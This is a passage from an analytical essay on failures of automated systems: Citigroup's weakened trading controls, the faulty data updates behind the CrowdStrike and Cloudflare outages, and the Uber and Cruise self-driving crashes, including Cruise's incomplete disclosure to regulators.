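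Citigroup had also weakened one of the controls that did operate. This control normally suspended trading in a stock after the price moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

Human monitoring again added little. The team that normally watched the algorithms was on leave, and the team covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, they called other desks and checked news services to find out why, but didn't connect the fall to the bank's own order. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the mistake first, after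 a risk screen showed a large, growing position in the wrong direction.

Within two weeks, Citigroup had added both missing hard blocks, returned the price threshold to 5%, and cut the limit on a single share order from $2 billion to $250 million. That speed suggests the technical work hadn't been the main obstacle. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading.

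### A router that lost its duplicate check

An earlier incident at Citigroup was much closer to Knight's. In January 2021, staff asked for some risk checks to be removed from the bank's order router because another system already performed them before orders arrived, reasoning similar to Varma's. The PRA found that a software bug then also switched off checks the bank had meant to keep, including the router's control against duplicate orders.

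Nobody noticed for four months. In May 2021, the router began sending orders for one stock to an exchange at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's staff had cancelled the parent order by 2:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. That would take about half an hour at 600 a second, so the router had probably been sending them for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

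The bank's monitoring teams received no alert because the control that should have triggered it had been disabled. Regularly testing the router with duplicate orders could have exposed the problem in January. The incident shows why a firm must test the remaining controls after removing one, though it doesn't show that every upstream check needs a copy in the router.

The bank had made another mismatched update in November 2020. A software release meant to apply price limits to clients' orders also applied them to baskets the bank was trading for itself. Nobody had told the trading desk about the change. A trader noticed that one basket was taking unusually long to sell, and the loss was minor.

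According to the PRA, Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and didn't follow a trade through all the systems. Staff had also bypassed the bank's procedures for changing limits. In a separate system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, though only 31 changes were increases.

The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. That same month, the bank's internal auditors warned that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, including those in the system involved in the 2022 error.

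Two firms are too few to show an industry-wide trend. Citigroup's automatic pre-trade controls were clearly stronger than Knight's had been, but the bank had applied them unevenly and could disable one without noticing. The PRA reported that the bank had fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified, and intended to fix the rest before the end of 2025.

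## CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025, when data updates crashed the programs reading them

Knight Capital's losses began because one server missed an update. By contrast, CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 each sent a faulty file to machines worldwide, and the programs that read it crashed. Both files contained data, which each company had tested less strictly than program code.

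CrowdStrike is a US security company whose Falcon software detects attacks on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a file of new detection rules to Windows computers, which began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices. Tokar (2026), in *The 21st Field*, notes that this was fewer than 1% of Windows machines but a large share of those running critical services. When CrowdStrike published its first findings on 24 July, the outage was still disrupting airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

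### A rule that needed a 21st input

Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, compares events there with rules that describe suspicious behaviour. Each rule has a fixed set of fields, one for each fact about the event. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a rule format for attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the format defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

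This fault did no harm for almost five months. When a field contains a wildcard, which matches any value, the sensor doesn't need to check the input. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the four rules it released in March and April. It also ran a stress test, which could show whether the format slowed computers down, but the test used a rule that matched every possible value, so it was unlikely to reveal a missing input.

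On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic validator checked the rules first, but it relied on the mistaken definition. Suppose $k$ is the highest field a rule examines, $m$ is the number of inputs in the definition and $n$ is the number the sensor supplies. The validator in effect tested the first of these conditions, when safety depended on the second:

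$$k \le m \qquad\qquad k \le n$$

With $k = 21$, $m = 21$ and $n = 20$, the rule passed the validator and was still unsafe.

The sensor kept its 20 inputs as a row of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. To find the 21st, it read the next number in memory and treated it as an address. The code checked for an address of zero, a common sign of a missing value, but in the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the number was neither zero nor a valid address.

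When an ordinary program reads an invalid memory address, usually only that program crashes. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can observe the whole system and block malware. After an error like this in the kernel, Windows stops the entire computer.

### Why the repair took days

CrowdStrike loads its kernel component early in start-up, to catch malware that launches before other programs. This made recovery much harder, because the faulty file stayed on each crashed computer's disk, and the computer could restart, read the file and crash again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million machines in such loops.

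Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it, but a computer that kept crashing often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Somebody then had to start it in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and large organisations had to do this one machine at a time.

By 24 July, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online compared with the week before the update, and by 29 July about 99% were, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of service on 24 July was probably well above 3%.

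### Slow releases for code and fast ones for rules

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

Detection rules skipped all these stages. CrowdStrike relied instead on the validator, the March stress test and the success of the earlier rules. Customers who cautiously stayed on an older version of the sensor were still exposed if that version was recent enough to use the new format. Microsoft's certification programme for sensor releases couldn't prevent the crashes either, because it tested each release with the rule files that existed at the time.

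CrowdStrike treated the rules differently because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. It also classed them as configuration data, not code. But a rule could determine which part of memory the code would read, so a bad rule could crash a computer just as a bad program could. The Stack, a technology publication, criticised CrowdStrike for relying on a validator without testing how rule updates behaved on actual computers.

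Even a very short first stage would probably have exposed the fault. Computers crashed the next time Windows reported named-pipe activity, so a few hundred test computers would soon have started going offline. Without that stage, the release crashed an average of about 109,000 devices for every minute the file was available.

### How a permissions change broke Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare carries roughly 20% of the world's web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). Websites send their visitors through its network, which stores copies of pages and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025, much of that network began returning error pages, taking down services including X, Substack and Canva.

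The trouble started with a file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The detector uses a learned model to estimate whether each page request comes from a person or an automated program. The model bases its estimate on traits of the request, called "features". Cloudflare generates a new file of features every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the detector can keep up with new bots.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the faulty file to a change in database permissions. The program that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. Previously, this query matched only one table. The new permissions also exposed underlying tables in another database, so the query returned duplicate entries.

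The detector could hold at most 200 features, because Cloudflare reserved the memory in advance to save time. It was using about 60, but the faulty file contained more than 200. Cloudflare says the change more than doubled the number of rows, which wouldn't by itself take 60 past 200. Perhaps the original file listed more features than the model used, but Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference.

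The code that loaded the file checked the limit and produced an error. But the next step used *unwrap*, a Rust-language command that halts the program if there is an error. Programmers often use it where they believe an error can't occur. Cloudflare's programmers had assumed that a file made by the company's own systems would be valid.

The program could instead have kept the previous file, which was working and only a few minutes old. A month later, in its plan *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare accepted that the program should have fallen back on validated defaults, losing at worst some recent fine-tuning of the bot detector. It also said that the network should have let traffic through even if the detector failed completely.

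Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic-handling program, which didn't crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked many people. Like the $-1$ price in Citigroup's trading software, the zero stood for a missing value but looked like a real one.

### The suspected attack

| Time (UTC) | Event on 18 November 2025 |
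|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions. |
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites begin to see errors. |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, beginning with a storage service that is also failing. |
| 13:05 | They route the storage and login services around the failing program, which reduces the damage. |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the bot detector's file is the trigger and work on restoring an older one. |
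| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and successfully test an old one. |
| 14:30 | They send the good file to the whole network, and most traffic recovers. |
| 17:06 | All services are working normally. |

Engineers first suspected a DDoS attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic, because the failure came and went, which internal errors rarely do. Cloudflare was applying the new permissions to its database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files. If a fraction $p$ of the cluster had the change, each new file was bad with probability roughly $p$. The network could therefore fail, recover five minutes later and fail again. The errors became constant once $p$ reached 1.

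Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted outside Cloudflare's network, also went down by coincidence. This and a recent series of very large DDoS attacks made an attack seem more likely.

Cloudflare rolled out the permissions change in stages, but this offered no protection because even the first updated part of the database could produce a file that went to the entire network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to recognise. A company therefore has to stage the release of the files a system produces as well as changes to the system itself.

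### The same mistake with different recoveries

In both outages, the file and the program reading it were built for lists of different lengths. CrowdStrike's sensor had no check for this, whereas Cloudflare's program had a check but no safe way to continue when a file failed it. CrowdStrike added a length check on 25 July 2024, but Cloudflare's outage shows that engineers also have to decide what the program should do with a bad file.

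CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but its customers spent days repairing computers. Cloudflare took about two hours to identify its file, then restored most traffic within an hour because it could still reach its own servers. A rollback is much more useful when failed machines can still receive the old version. Spare machines reading the same file would also have failed, which is known as a common-cause failure.

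Better training wouldn't have prevented either outage, because neither came from a bad judgement by a learned model. CrowdStrike says the rules were separate from its AI detection, and Cloudflare's model received an unusable list of inputs.

### What a delay would cost

Security companies have good reason to send updates quickly, because while they test a new rule, attackers can break into computers it would have protected. Cloudflare says its detector needs frequent updates because malicious bot operators change their tactics quickly. Delays may also be getting more dangerous. In a September 2026 announcement from CrowdStrike (2026), chief executive George Kurtz said that AI "hasn't changed the attack, it has changed its speed". He was promoting a product that responds to attacks in real time, but a shorter time between discovery and attack would increase the risk from any delay.

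A simple comparison shows how much delay is reasonable. Suppose an update has a probability $q$ of being faulty, and a faulty update would crash $L$ computers. The company sends it to a share $s$ of them first and waits $D$ hours. If attackers break into $a$ extra computers for each hour of delay, staging reduces the total number of damaged computers when

$$q\,(1-s)\,L > a\,D$$

In an invented example, one update in 10,000 is faulty, $L$ is 8.5 million and the first stage contains 1% of the computers. The left side is then about 840, so a one-hour wait is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 840 extra break-ins. If a break-in does ten times as much damage as a crash, the threshold falls to 84. The calculation assumes the first stage always reveals the fault, which is realistic for an immediate crash but not for subtler problems.

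The argument for speed is strongest when an attack is already under way, but it is weak for the updates that caused these outages. CrowdStrike's July rules were meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so waiting an hour would probably have done little harm. Cloudflare's detector could have used an older file with only a small loss of accuracy. In its December plan, Cloudflare said that the ability to change the network almost instantly was useful but "rarely necessary".

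### What CrowdStrike changed

By 6 August 2024, CrowdStrike had made or scheduled several fixes. From 27 July, its build tools checked that the sensor supplied as many inputs as the definition required. CrowdStrike also created tests that put a specific value in every field and began testing every new rule, not just the first in each format. It planned to release corrected sensors by 9 August and an improved validator by 19 August.

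CrowdStrike also said it had added stages to its release system. It would collect data between stages, and customers could choose when and where to install new rules. It hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. These statements date from less than three weeks after the crash, so they are better evidence of what CrowdStrike repaired than of how well the new stages have worked since.

Moving more of Falcon out of the kernel would limit the damage from faults that testing misses. CrowdStrike said it would move more out as Windows added support, but that significant work remained before a security product could run without a kernel component.

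### Cloudflare's next two outages

Cloudflare had another serious outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the first and before it had finished the changes it promised in November. Errors affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes.

According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, by gradually increasing the amount of data its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount, so the engineers switched it off through a system that sent settings to every server within seconds.

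They used a kill switch, a control for quickly turning off a rule that causes problems, to disable the tool's rules. It skipped the rule correctly, but the program failed when a later piece of code looked for the result that the rule would have produced. The bug had been there for years, but they had only used the kill switch on other types of rules before.

Cloudflare was rolling out the urgent change slowly, but a minor adjustment that could have waited caused the outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches because operators need ways to adjust a system when it behaves unexpectedly. That is right, but a kill switch needs to be tested on every kind of rule it might have to stop.

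In November, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic program returned errors while the older one kept running with wrong scores. In December, only the older version failed. Switching to the newer version would have prevented the December outage but not the November one.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare set out its "Code Orange" programme. The company put new software through several stages, with automatic rollback if something went wrong, but acknowledged that it had not done this for configuration changes. It promised to extend the process to configuration in all production systems by the end of March 2026.

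Code Orange then contributed to another outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it traffic for those addresses. Staff removed addresses by hand when customers asked, and engineers were automating this risky job as part of Code Orange. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the new program was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion, but it sent the request with an empty value. The server returned every customer-owned block of addresses, and the program began deleting them all.

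An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and some of the services behind them had become unreachable. Customers could restore many of the blocks themselves, but engineers had to repair about 300. Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, notes that the team was trying to make changes safer when it hit an unknown bug in the automation. The damage stayed limited because the program deleted blocks one after another. Cloudflare's tests had covered a customer removing addresses, but not a program doing so without a customer's request. After the outage, Cloudflare promised an automatic stop for unusually fast or widespread withdrawals. This resembles the limit on total orders that Knight needed,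 and it would work even if engineers hadn't foreseen the bug.

### Whether Cloudflare's changes have worked

In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the programme. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if there is trouble. If a program can't read a new file, it should keep using the last good one. If it has no good file, it should either let traffic through or block it, whichever engineers chose in advance.

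Cloudflare also banned *unwrap* outside tests and certain build files, and it uses AI code reviews to flag violations of its coding rules. It created emergency access routes for 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff. It says the work would have prevented both the November and December outages. This is convincing for November, because either a staged release or keeping the last file would probably have prevented that outage. However, Cloudflare says only that "most" internal configuration changes now go out gradually.

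Later incidents have been smaller, at least in how much of the network they affected:

- In early June 2026, Tech Times reported a hardware fault in Dallas that caused errors for about 20 minutes. It also reported a problem with some websites' security certificates that came back two days after Cloudflare had fixed it.
- On 23 October, a connectivity provider's failure disrupted traffic in North America for almost three hours, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Oct 23, 2026* (2026).
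- Four days later, some websites became slow or unreachable. Cloudflare blamed other companies' firewalls, which had recently received updates, as La Nación's *Cloudflare tiene problemas de funcionamiento que afectan a media internet* reported.
- On 26 November, Cloudflare's customer dashboard partly failed, but stored web pages and security features kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026).

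Only the certificate problem counts directly against the programme, which was supposed to stop old faults from returning. The provider failure and the hardware fault didn't involve bad configuration files, so they are little help in judging Snapstone. The absence of another global outage is encouraging but weak evidence, because Cloudflare had gone more than six years before November 2025 without an outage that stopped most of its main traffic, and it didn't have Snapstone then.

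### Many sectors with one supplier

These faults caused so much disruption because many organisations depended on the same supplier. If an airline and a hospital both use CrowdStrike's Falcon software, one bad file can crash computers at both.

A Microsoft failure on 12 November 2026 shows how far this dependence extends. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of prescription delays, and a European bond repurchase stopped. Microsoft attributed the failure to server problems, so a faulty data update isn't known to have caused it. One estimate put insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

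After Cloudflare's November outage, an expert quoted in Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) advised companies to use more than one provider for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and to divide their applications so that one provider's failure doesn't spread. A backup provider is useful only if customers can switch to it during an outage. But in November, many couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

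A hospital could apply the nuclear regulators' idea of diversity to security software by installing different products on different groups of computers. This would cost more and give attackers two sets of weaknesses to look for.

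## Uber in Tempe in 2018 and Cruise in San Francisco in 2023, two design failures in self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped briefly, then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet.

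The main problems in both crashes were design flaws. Uber's software repeatedly discarded what it had recorded about a moving person, and Cruise's software moved a car that should have stayed where it was. Nobody has traced either crash to a faulty update like those at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

### From first detection to impact in Tempe

The fullest account of the first crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. The car drove itself along mapped routes, while an operator in the driver's seat was meant to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

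At 9:58 p.m. the car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk. The radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
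| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
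| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible. The software classed the situation as an emergency but didn't brake. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and pushed her underneath, and she came to rest 75 feet away.

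### How each new label erased her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a "goal" typical of that kind of object. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

When the label changed, the software started a new record and ignored the earlier positions. Suppose $y_k$ is an object's latest position across the road and $y_{k-1}$ is the one before, measured $\Delta t$ seconds earlier. A simple forecast of its position $h$ seconds from now is

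$$\hat{y}(h) = y_k + v\,h, \qquad v = \frac{y_k - y_{k-1}}{\Delta t}$$

Calculating the sideways speed $v$ requires two positions. After each change of label, the software had only one, so it in effect used zero for $v$. It treated an unknown value as an ordinary number, as in the earlier cases of missing readings.

Herzberg entered the left lane about 3.9 seconds before impact. The lane was 13.6 feet wide and she crossed it before the car hit her, so she was moving at least 3.5 feet a second. A forecast using this speed would have put her in the car's lane. The system used a speed of zero instead, so it predicted she would stay where she was.

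When a label lasted long enough to give the software some history, the goal led it to predict wrongly that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Herzberg was walking across both lanes, and neither kind of prediction showed her crossing until she was almost in front of the car.

The software also didn't assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road if they were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. It never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB says at one point that this was because there was no crosswalk, but elsewhere says that the software could identify pedestrians in such places and only failed to assign them the goal. The second account fits the description of the design better. It doesn't explain why the software kept changing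 her label, although a person pushing a bicycle at night is probably hard to classify.

The common summary, that Uber forgot about jaywalkers, therefore explains only part of the crash. The software might have worked without a jaywalking goal if the label had been stable, or with unstable labels if it had kept the old positions. Uber's design let both problems occur together, which made each one worse.

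### What the one-second wait was for

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression".

Uber was worried about false alarms. If the software braked hard for an object that wasn't there, the car behind might hit the Uber. The one-second wait gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the wait began.

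If the hazard was still there after a second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the crash. If so, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but didn't brake hard to make the collision less severe.

In Tempe, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began. Stopping from 43 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes almost 27 metres, so the software was right that it couldn't stop in time. Braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but the limit on how quickly the braking could increase would have allowed only a small reduction. If braking builds up at a constant rate $j$, the speed lost after $t$ seconds is

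$$\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,j\,t^2$$

With $j = 5$ and $t = 1.2$, the car loses 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. It would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph under the same simple assumptions. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

The prediction errors had used up more than four seconds before the one-second wait began. Removing the wait would have helped little unless Uber had also changed the other limits, so accounts that blame it for Herzberg's death give it too much weight.

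### The Volvo's own emergency brakes

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

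These were real engineering problems, but Uber could have solved them before testing at 45 mph. After the crash, it changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set rules for which braking command took priority.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement to test what its system would have done. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly slower than the car was going when it would have needed to brake.

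A more independent test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the general conclusion. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The factory system would have given Uber's car a nearly independent way to brake, because it had its own sensors and didn't rely on how Uber's software classified objects.

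### The operator and the Board's findings

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records don't support this.

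The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address "automation complacency" as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, her impairment by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

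Automation complacency is the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and do worse when failures are rare.

That finding makes it hard to attribute the crash to the operator alone. She broke a clear rule, but Uber had made her the main safeguard in emergencies and seldom checked whether she was doing the job. Cameras filmed operators throughout their trips, but supervisors usually watched the recordings only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy and dismissed nine of them, so managers knew that operators used their phones.

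Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Arizona required little of companies that tested with an operator on board, and they didn't need to apply or submit a safety plan. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in the state as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications and have experts review them. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require safety reports and evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted such reports voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California.

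Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they wouldn't charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Only the operator was convicted, although the NTSB had also faulted Uber.

### Uber's fixes, and tests it could have run earlier

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second wait and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It also put two people in each car, added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department.

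In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied in detail, so the result is good evidence that Uber fixed that sequence of errors but weaker evidence that the software would avoid other pedestrians. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the wait, but that was on a short route at 25 mph, and false alarms could be a bigger problem at 45 mph.

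More driving alone was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Uber's test fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed outside crosswalks, but it had left jaywalking out of the software's list of goals.

Uber could have found the flaw by checking its recordings. After each trip, a program could have compared each object's predicted position with its actual position a few seconds later. This would have revealed pedestrians who crossed two lanes while the software classed them as stationary, even if no collision followed.

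Engineers could also have fed the software a track of a person walking across the road and changed the label every half second. Because the positions would be the same in every run, the predicted path should stay roughly the same. In Uber's software, it would have changed abruptly at each new label. Engineers could run this test without knowing how often labels change on real roads, and it would probably have cost little compared with thousands of miles of driving.

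### The collision in San Francisco

By 2023 Cruise was running taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. After the October crash, it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state (Cruise, 2024).

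Large parts of Exponent's analysis are redacted, as Stanford CIS (2024) notes in a commentary on the reports. The commentary also notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's conclusions and its measurements of speed and time are public, but much of the reasoning that connects them is not.

At about 9:29 p.m., the pedestrian was crossing Fifth Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The driver fled. The robotaxi was in the next lane, slightly behind the Nissan.

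| Seconds from the robotaxi's contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer slightly right. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a brief stop. |
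| +5.8 | While the car is moving again, a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to its final stop. |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would then have needed more than a second to stop.

The software reacted faster than a person would have, but it started from a poor prediction. It predicted whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether the Nissan might hit her. The robotaxi continued to speed up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

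Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but its own calculation seems to contradict this. It found that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough. The Nissan hit her about two seconds before that moment, so a robotaxi that braked immediately should have stopped in time. Perhaps the redacted pages explain the difference. Either way, there is a good case for programming a robotaxi to slow down when it detects a person being hit in the next lane.

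### Why the robotaxi pulled over

After first stopping, the robotaxi moved forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. If it had stayed where it first stopped, the crash would have been mainly the Nissan driver's fault.

Cruise's software selected its response according to the type of collision. The appropriate response here was an emergency stop, which would have kept the car still. However, the software had lost track of the pedestrian's exact position and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Its response to a side collision was to move the car to the outermost lane before stopping.

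The car was already in the outermost lane, so this response shouldn't have moved it. But Cruise's digital map had the lane's outer edge in the wrong place, and the software calculated that the car had to move right. Exponent treated the software's mistaken detection of a side collision as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. A correct map would probably have prevented the dragging even with the collision misidentified.

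The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped only because a check meant for faults in the car happened to detect that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, after the woman's body had resisted its movement.

Both cars lost track of a person, but for different reasons. In Tempe, the changing labels were an important cause. In San Francisco, the software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Its label for her also came and went, but Exponent found that this didn't affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

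Exponent also compared the software with a human driver at this stage, and the software did much worse. An alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have got out to look before driving on.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's failure to explain the dragging was a separate problem from its software defect. The defect would have needed the same repair even if Cruise had described the crash fully that night.

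At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. By the time Cruise briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day, more than 100 employees knew, including some of those giving the briefings.

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let them ask questions. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud in those meetings, though they discussed it that day with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting.

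Early news reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting them. They showed journalists a shorter video that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. When they learned about the dragging, they didn't correct their incomplete account to the press.

Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But it didn't interview any regulators, and it couldn't establish by forensic analysis which video the DMV had seen. Cruise and General Motors were its clients. Its conclusion about employees' intentions is more open to question than its well-documented account of what they knew.

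These details are easy to lose in a summary. Luu, who wrote notes on the review, read five news stories about it and thought four were probably written by people who hadn't read the report itself.

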